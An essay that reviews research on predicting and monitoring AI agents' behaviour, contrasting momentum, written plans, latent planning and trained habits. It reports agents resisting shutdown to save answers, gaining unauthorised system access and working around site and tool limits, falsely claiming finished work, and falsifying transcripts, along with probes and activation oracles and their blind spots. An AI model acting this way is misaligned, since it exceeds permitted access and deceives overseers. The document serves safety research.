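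They disagree mainly about how far instructions can control a model. The researcher argues that if the goal comes from the prompt, a developer can also put limits there and say that they come first. If the goal came from training and stayed the same across sessions, those limits might not work. Another commenter suggested testing this directly by training a goal into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, then seeing whether the model resists a shutdown that conflicts with the goal. The researchers expected more resistance from a model trained this way.

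The narrow kind of resistance is relevant to the question of momentum because it involves a simple plan. When Gemini writes that a shutdown would lose its answers and then tries to save them, it has connected an action to a later outcome, and the written plan seems to guide its behavior. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with reasoning from a run in which the answers were already safe, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with locked files, and checking whether the model then accepts the shutdown.

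### The habit of finishing

Reinforcement learning could give a model a habit of finishing tasks. If a program scores only the finished result, a model that reports that it is blocked gets the same score as one that gives up at once, while a model that finds a way around the block may get full marks. After enough of this training, a model might treat any task as though its result will be scored.

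*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence for such a habit. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that did not mention one. Other training tasks had included a reviewer, and the model had carried the behaviour over. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the tasks.

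The company then tested the effect of training more directly. It further trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating instead of doing the work. It put this model into simulated security incidents, along with the same model from before the extra training and several of the company's public models. The model with the extra training was willing to carry out long sequences of potentially harmful actions to succeed at its task. None of the others misbehaved to the same degree.

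This comparison tests for a trained habit, since the scenarios were the same and the training differed. Momentum from the context alone can't explain the gap. But Anthropic chose tasks that rewarded cheating, and another language model simulated the results of every action. The experiment shows that bad training can produce a reckless determination to succeed. It is less direct evidence that ordinary training, on tasks with honest solutions, produces a milder version of it.

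Anthropic began this work after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic, the models were only trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. The company had told the models that the exercises were simulated, and it suspects that they explained away signs that the systems were real. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make the real setting clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so believing it was a test can't fully explain the model's behaviour in that transcript.

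Less dramatic cases have turned up elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- getting around the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

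In most of the cases described in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the summer's incidents. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases resemble the PocketOS agent's search for another key. Either a habit of finishing or momentum towards the current task would lead an agent to try another method when one is blocked. A collection of unintended actions also leaves out the times when Claude met a restriction and stopped, so it can't show how strong the tendency is. Anthropic's advice to outside testers suggests that the tendency is common in at least one situation. Anthropic asks them to confirm that every security challenge has a solution, because agents that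 can't complete a task often look for other ways to do so.

### Agents that finish too soon

In several recent tests, agents on long jobs more often stopped before the work was done than carried on for too long. If agents simply tended to keep going, carrying on for too long would be their main failure.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) has agents handle long cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and 219 because it reached the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work. In 717 closing summaries, the agent clearly claimed that the case was complete, but 233 of these summaries came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

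An agent can also stop almost immediately. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a research project in several stages. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that it had completed the first stage, and stopped after about 65 seconds with "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiments, and nobody was there to give it another instruction.

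Models differ a great deal in how often they stop on their own. *DeployBench* (2026) asks agents to get the software from research papers running. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs itself, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only 5 of 27, and the rest reached a limit on time or steps. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build a whole software project from a description, Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished within 100 turns on 49 per cent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. That benchmark treats any finish within 100 turns as early, so it would also count a model that did good work quickly as stopping early.

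Many of these agents seem to have believed they were done. The agent reported success in 60 of the 102 failed DeployBench runs that it ended itself. Agents often ran a check first, but they checked the wrong target or used an easier test than the researchers did. In BABA-Bench, the main problem was that agents never found the remaining steps. An agent that misjudges its progress will stop early even if it intends to finish.

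Some newer models are better at judging whether they have succeeded, though they still recognise failure less reliably than success. *CodeActionBench* (2026) has agents write code to control a robot arm and then say whether they succeeded. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts and failure in 14 of its 20 failed ones. Claude Opus 5, running in the researchers' own agent program, correctly reported success in 36 of 37 successful attempts and failure in 14 of 38 failed ones.

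Misjudgement can't explain every case. In another 32 of the 102 DeployBench runs, the agent reported only partial success and stopped anyway.

### Counting to a hundred

Stopping early is easier to study when the agent knows exactly how much work to do. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced PushBench in *Push Your Agent*. In this benchmark, an agent has to find a set number of items, such as 100 files in a software project that match a description. Each item is fairly easy to find. After each submission, a checking program shows the agent whether the item was accepted and how many are left.

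A run succeeds when the number of different valid items reaches the target $N$:

$$|\{x\in D_t: V(x)=1\}|\ge N.$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of distinct items the agent has submitted by step $t$, and $V(x)=1$ means that the checker accepts item $x$. When a run ends below the target, Cai and colleagues call it a *false completion* if the agent claims to have finished, and *premature stopping* if it gives up or turns to the user without making that claim.

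They ran three OpenAI models on 36 tasks with targets of 10, 25, 50 or 100 items, using the same agent program, LangGraph:

| Model | Reached the target | Stopped prematurely | Ran out of steps | Duplicate submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% | 0% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 8% | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 58% | 25% | 66% |

GPT-4.1 mini behaved much as the momentum view predicts, submitting the same items repeatedly until it ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 also repeated itself, but in more than half its runs it gave up with steps left, even though the target was explicit.

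The surrounding program also affects how often a model stops too early. In a second set of tasks, where the agent had to make and check small edits, GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 46 per cent of runs in one program and never in LangGraph, where it used up all its steps. It completed no tasks in either program. GPT-4.1 mini never stopped too early when looking for files in LangGraph, but did so in 58 per cent of runs once the researchers gave it a memory of its earlier actions. So a model's rate of stopping too early in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

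Forcing agents to continue helped only slightly, because they were losing track of their work as well as giving up. When the program refused to let GPT-5.4 stop below the target, its success rate in LangGraph rose from 17 to 22 per cent. The rate rose to 78 per cent when the program also kept track of what the agent had seen and submitted, and filtered out repeats.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each reached the target in seven of nine tasks with 50 items, but in only three of nine with 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items and the number remaining changed neither result, so unclear instructions are a poor explanation for these failures, though nine tasks is a small sample. In the shutdown quiz, by contrast, better wording removed most of the problem.

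### Why would the same agents do both?

Plain momentum doesn't predict that an agent will stop early, because a message that ends the job breaks a long pattern of searches and submissions. Self-preservation predicts it even less, since an agent that wanted to keep running would have no reason to end its session with work left to do.

Momentum could still explain why an agent stops too early. Reports close with a summary, so an agent that has just summarised its progress may continue with a sign-off, as Qwen3.7-Max did. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by adding either a tidy summary or the same facts as a list of open items to the history of a half-finished job, then comparing how often the agent stops.

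Chance could also account for some early stops. An agent that wrongly decides to continue can reconsider at the next step, but one that wrongly decides to stop usually can't, so small chances of stopping add up over a long run, as small error rates do in LeCun's argument. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step, 26 per cent of runs would end within 30 steps, the PushBench limit for 10 items, and 84 per cent would end within the 180 steps allowed for 100 items. An agent could therefore abandon most long jobs even if it was very unlikely to stop at any given step. Resampling from just before the agent gave up would show whether a stop was due to chance.

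A trained habit can produce both kinds of behaviour if training rewards an acceptable result and also charges for length. Developers have reason to discourage needlessly long answers, which cost money and time. Suppose that $p(n)$ is the chance that a grader accepts the work after $n$ steps, and each step costs $c$. The model's expected reward is

$$R(n)=p(n)-cn,$$

and another step is worth taking only if it raises $p$ by more than $c$. With a cost of 0.001 per step, a model that needs two more steps to submit its answers gives up 0.002 to gain nearly the whole reward, so it pays to press on past a shutdown notice. On a long job with a lenient grader, the next twenty steps might cost 0.02 and raise the chance of acceptance by 0.01, so it pays to stop. A strict target of 100 items makes stopping at 60 worthless, but a habit formed on shorter or more leniently graded jobs could carry over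 to it.

If this explanation is right, an agent's persistence depends on how close it seems to be to producing something a grader would accept. It would try hard to get past an obstacle near the end of a short task, tend to stop in the middle of a long one, and accept a shutdown once it had submitted its answers, as the models in Google DeepMind's quiz did. The explanation also fits the large differences between models, although those models differ in ability as well as training.

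The habit explanation can fit almost any result after the fact if the assumed penalty for length is adjustable. A fair test would train copies of one model with different length penalties and restart them all from the same unfinished transcript. If the habit explanation is right, the copies with higher penalties should stop sooner. If stopping depends only on the text, all the copies should stop at about the same rate.

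## What each view predicts about an agent's next action

People can stretch any of the four explanations to fit what an agent has already done. To use them for prediction, someone has to write down, before the agent acts, what each one predicts.

Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a company's data. It has a goal from its user, a written plan, and a record of forty similar commands. The table gives the next action that each explanation, taken alone, predicts in five situations.

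| Situation | Continuation from context alone | Steering by a written plan | Latent planning | Trained habit of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle appears | Repeats recent steps, or does what usually follows such an error in text | Uses the plan's fallback, or retries the planned step | Takes a new route and prepares for it | Tries anything that might complete the job |
| The history goes but the state stays | Changes a lot | Changes if the plan went too | Changes little | Changes little |
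| Someone edits one line of the plan | Changes little | Follows the edit | Changes little, or restores the old plan | Changes little |
| The agent inherits another agent's transcript | Continues the other agent's pattern | Follows any plan in the transcript | Works from the goal and the state | Varies with the model's training |
| The user withdraws the goal midway | Carries on, especially after a long run | Carries on until the plan changes | Stops or changes course | Carries on to something that looks finished |

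An agent's response to an obstacle is the least informative of these tests, because looking for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a key, is consistent with every explanation. An inherited transcript is more useful because different models can continue the same text. Their continuations should be much the same if the text alone determines the next step, but should differ if trained habits shape it.

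Predictions based on latent planning are the least certain, because a model builds any latent plan from the text it reads, and editing that text may change the plan. A model that made a new plan at each step from the goal and the state of the files would act the same after most edits to its history, but one that planned from its last few commands would be hard to distinguish from a model driven by momentum.

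The results so far support different views for different models. Most models that took over an investment fund from an agent that had drifted from its goal followed that agent's example, but GPT-5.1 returned to the goal. Qwen3-8B often acted on reasoning that researchers had swapped in from another situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a shutdown once its instructions gave the shutdown priority over the task.

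### A worked forecast

Suppose a coding agent has run into a login error, and its transcript stops just before its next command. Researchers restart it 100 times in each of three conditions and count how often it deletes a storage volume. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| What the agent can read | Runs with a deletion | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60 of 100 | 50 to 69% |
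| Only a summary of the current state | 15 of 100 | 9 to 23% |
| Full history without the written plan | 55 of 100 | 45 to 64% |

Replacing the history with a summary lowers the deletion rate by 45 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about 33 to 57. That drop is too large to be chance, so something in the history beyond the facts in the summary makes deletion more likely, as the momentum view predicts.

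The written-plan view also predicts this result if the summary leaves out the plan. Deleting only the plan helps separate the two views. Doing so lowers the rate by just 5 points, so the missing plan doesn't seem to explain the much larger fall. But the range for that difference is from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 9, so the plan could still have a moderate effect. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 1,500 runs in each condition.

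The agent may also rewrite the removed plan, as models did in the blackmail test, so the researchers would have to count those runs separately. Even if deletions were much more common in those runs, this wouldn't prove the plan caused them, because those runs might have ended in a deletion anyway.

The summary result also doesn't isolate momentum. A summary is shorter than the history, and it may make explicit that the volume holds live data, which the agent would otherwise have to infer. A better comparison would keep the length and the facts the same and change only the earlier commands, as the maze experiment did with its two sets of opening moves.

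These counts provide almost no evidence about latent planning or trained habits. An agent might form an internal plan to delete the volume in all 60 runs, or in none. To test for a habit, the researchers would have to run a differently trained model in the same three conditions.

A forecaster can predict this agent's next command without deciding which explanation is right. The restarts give an estimate of 60 per cent and suggest that clearing the history would make the agent safer. The explanations matter for predicting what the agent would do in situations that nobody has sampled.

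### Do longer runs become harder to predict?

A forecast from past runs is only useful if an agent behaves consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they fail. The work came out of a research fellowship run by Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family the same questions at least 30 times each, then divided the errors into two parts:

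$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when it is all variance.

For coding agents, the researchers recorded which tests each bug fix passed. If an agent passes a particular test with probability $q$, its error on that test is $1-q$, which splits into

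$$1-q=(1-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Suppose two agents have the same average score, each passing one of the two tests a fix has to pass. One agent always passes the first test and fails the second, so its incoherence is 0. The other passes each test half the time, so its incoherence is 0.5. The first agent's failures are much easier to predict.

On every task and model tested, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer runs tend to come from harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer half was still considerably less consistent, although both halves scored about the same on average. They call the link between length and incoherence their most robust result.

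Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, their incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

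Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

That conclusion depends partly on what incoherence measures. It is a share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable, as the researchers point out. For an unwanted action that happens with probability $p$, incoherence is $1-p$. The invented agent that deletes a volume in 60 of 100 runs scores 0.40, and the same agent with a summary scores 0.85, although it is much safer. An agent that sabotaged its user in one run out of 100, following a careful plan each time, would score 0.99, the same as an agent that caused the harm by accident equally often.

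An agent that behaves inconsistently between runs may also be following a plan in each one. It may pick one of several plans by chance and then follow it closely, much as GPT-3.5 picked the wrong actress and then invented a film credit to match. Its actions would be hard to predict before it wrote the plan and easy to predict afterwards. Researchers could test for this by restarting each run from the point where the plan is complete and measuring consistency again.

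Length itself may not cause the inconsistency, because a run may be long as a result of the agent getting lost early on. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, which generally makes them think for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen.

The method also needs a known right answer, which Hägele and colleagues say limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals. They believe their tasks rewarded what they intended. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve. The experiments date from summer 2025, so the exact levels may not hold for current models.

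One run of a long job is a weak guide to the next. Averaging many attempts reduces the variance, and in a test with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. This works better for an agent's proposals than for its actions, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

### How hard does an agent try?

An agent can be consistent without making much effort to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it has been given:

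$$GD=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random actions}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{result of random actions}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10 per cent. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres, careful measurement would give 17, and the model's tower is 16. Its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring ability allows.

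The researchers estimated each ability by testing it separately, then simulated how well the model would do if it used that ability fully in the larger task. All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. A separate check suggested the longer context didn't explain the drop.

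A tendency to finish promptly could explain why models measure less carefully than they are able to. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may train models to give short answers and complete tasks on time, which would compete with measuring carefully. A similar trained habit could make an agent stop early on a long job. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

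Results from another task count somewhat against simple momentum. The models had to choose how to arrange the blocks into two towers and then build the towers, while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash handled the building step about as well in this larger task as when it was their only task.

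The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, so a model's score on one task may help predict its effort on another. But the researchers tested only block-stacking, and they left out reasoning models because these often invented the program's replies. Several scores also depend on persistence, which may be a poor sign of purpose because a model stuck in a loop can keep issuing the measuring command and appear very thorough.

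Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by how much an action depends on the value of its outcome. To test this, they may make a reward less attractive and see whether the subject still works for it. The closest test for an agent is to withdraw the goal midway through the task, leave the record of its earlier commands unchanged, and count how many more steps the agent takes towards the old goal.

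### A word the model didn't choose

Researchers can also ask a model whether it meant to do something, then check its answer against its activations, as Lindsey did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Anthropic presents the paper on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* as evidence that "language models can introspect on their internal states".

In one experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude tended to call the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a representation of the word to the activations at earlier positions, Claude more often said it had meant to use the word, and could give a reason for choosing it.

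The visible text was the same in both cases, so the text alone can't explain the change. Claude's answer seems to depend partly on whether its earlier activations had favoured the word. One would want that sort of check before believing an agent's account of its own intentions. But Claude also gave a false account in the experiment, claiming to have intended a word that Lindsey had inserted.

The equivalent test for an agent would be to insert a command into its transcript and ask whether it had intended to issue that command. If the agent disowned inserted commands and accepted its own, its answers would contain some information about its earlier state. The PocketOS confession came with no such test. Even an agent that reliably told the two kinds of command apart might only be reporting that a command had seemed likely, which would not show that it had planned the command several steps earlier.

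### Decisions that a probe can find early

Researchers can use probes to predict an action without asking the agent. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that, before a model has written any reasoning, its activations can sometimes reveal whether it will use a tool. They also found that pushing the activations against that decision made the models deliberate for longer.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes could predict tool use across most layers and positions of nearly every model tested, on arithmetic and general factual questions. The predictions had a correlation of at least 0.4 with what the models did, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model used a tool half the time, 0.4 would mean being right about 70 per cent of the time, which is useful but far from certain. The signal was stronger in late layers and close to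 the action. Steering could also reverse the action, so some of this information affects what the model does.

A model's activations can indicate that a question needs a tool even when the model doesn't go on to call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe reads the prompt's activations and estimates whether the question needs a tool. The program then starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question," and the model makes better decisions when it continues from there. So the activations contained useful information that the model had not been using fully, and the added sentence helped the model use it. A forecaster who mistook that information for a decision would sometimes predict tool calls that the model doesn't make.

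These probes concern the next action, or one that follows a stretch of reasoning. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) extends the idea to how an agent's tool calls depend on one another. This comes closer to covering a whole task, but a probe could decode how past calls fit together even if the model had no plan for future ones.

### Translating activations into text

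A probe detects only what its designer chose to look for. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations more freely. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction resembles the original, on the principle that a text missing something important will produce a poor reconstruction. After training, the autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

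The method also lets researchers edit a plan in words. In the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the line break. They converted both versions back into activations and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference, and it wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

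A second edit is harder to explain as just making a word more likely. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single position in the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit changed only what would happen if it gave an even one. This suggests that the model represented a consequence and chose its answer accordingly, though it was choosing only one number.

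In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum and told it to run code, but rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later retrieved that result, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. The internal result outweighed newer text, which counts against a momentum view in which the latest text always dominates. However, the model had retained an answer rather than a plan of action.

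The translations often contain false details. When the researchers checked claims about the text the model had read, broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. Nobody can check claims about what the model intends as directly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. One could ask an oracle whether an agent is about to delete something. But developers train oracles partly to predict the tokens that follow an activation, so the oracle might infer a likely next step that the agent had not yet chosen.

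An oracle's failure to report something is also weak evidence that it is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's stated confidence may not help either, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that this confidence did not reflect uncertainty present in the activations.

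The weaknesses of these tools matter more if models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. According to the update, which Anthropic published on 3 December, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If an agent writes down less of its planning, deleting a line of its written plan will reveal less about what it will do.

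Investigators of a real incident may have only the text. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how, in July, agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days studying about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. According to Henry, the published reports mention no examination of the model's activations. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with "agentic behaviour and long chains of thought".

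### Suppressing a future action

Stronger evidence would look like the carrot couplet, where suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. For an agent, the equivalent test is to suppress a future action and see whether the steps that prepare for it change too.

The preparation has to depend on the later action without being a familiar companion to it. Checking the backups before deleting a volume would be a poor choice, because the two go together in many texts, and a representation of deletion might bring backups to mind without any plan. An arbitrary company rule avoids this. Suppose an agent must file a blue ticket before deleting an old volume and a green one before archiving it, and that twenty routine commands separate the ticket from the final action. The experiment could then go as follows:

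1. Write several hundred versions of the job in which details such as storage costs favour deletion or archiving. Swap the colours in half of them.
2. In some of the versions, record the activations before the agent files its ticket, and find a direction that predicts whether it will delete the volume. Leave out any run in which the agent has already written down its choice.
3. In the remaining versions, subtract that direction until the agent has filed the ticket, then let it continue normally.
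4. Repeat step 3 with random directions of the same strength.

Researchers need many versions because restarts from the same text have identical activations up to the restart, so those activations can't distinguish a run that will end in deletion from one that won't.

The possible results would mean different things:

| Ticket | Final action | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the colour for archiving | Switches to archiving | The agent was choosing its ticket to suit a planned deletion |
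| Stays the same | Switches to archiving | The direction affects the later choice, but the agent wasn't using it to prepare |
| Switches | Stays the same | The direction affects the ticket, or the agent decided again afterwards |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The agent doesn't rely on this direction, or has the same information elsewhere |

A switch in both would be convincing only if it also happened in the versions with swapped colours. Otherwise, the direction might simply make the agent favour green. If random directions caused the same switches, the intervention would probably just be disrupting the agent.

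The ticket matters more than the final action because once an agent has filed a ticket for archiving, the ticket is in its context and may be enough to make it archive the volume. The same problem arises if the agent writes "I'll archive this" before filing the ticket. The intervention would then have changed a written plan, and the researchers would have to remove that sentence to find out whether the activations could affect the ticket without it.

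The effect may be small, since editing the rhyme in Opus 4.6 worked only about half the time. With 100 runs in each condition, the researchers could reliably detect a change of about 20 percentage points. They could also give the agent a record of thirty earlier jobs in which it had always filed blue tickets. If it kept filing blue tickets when its own later action called for green, its history would be influencing it more than its preparation, and the number of earlier tickets needed to produce that mistake would measure the strength of the momentum.
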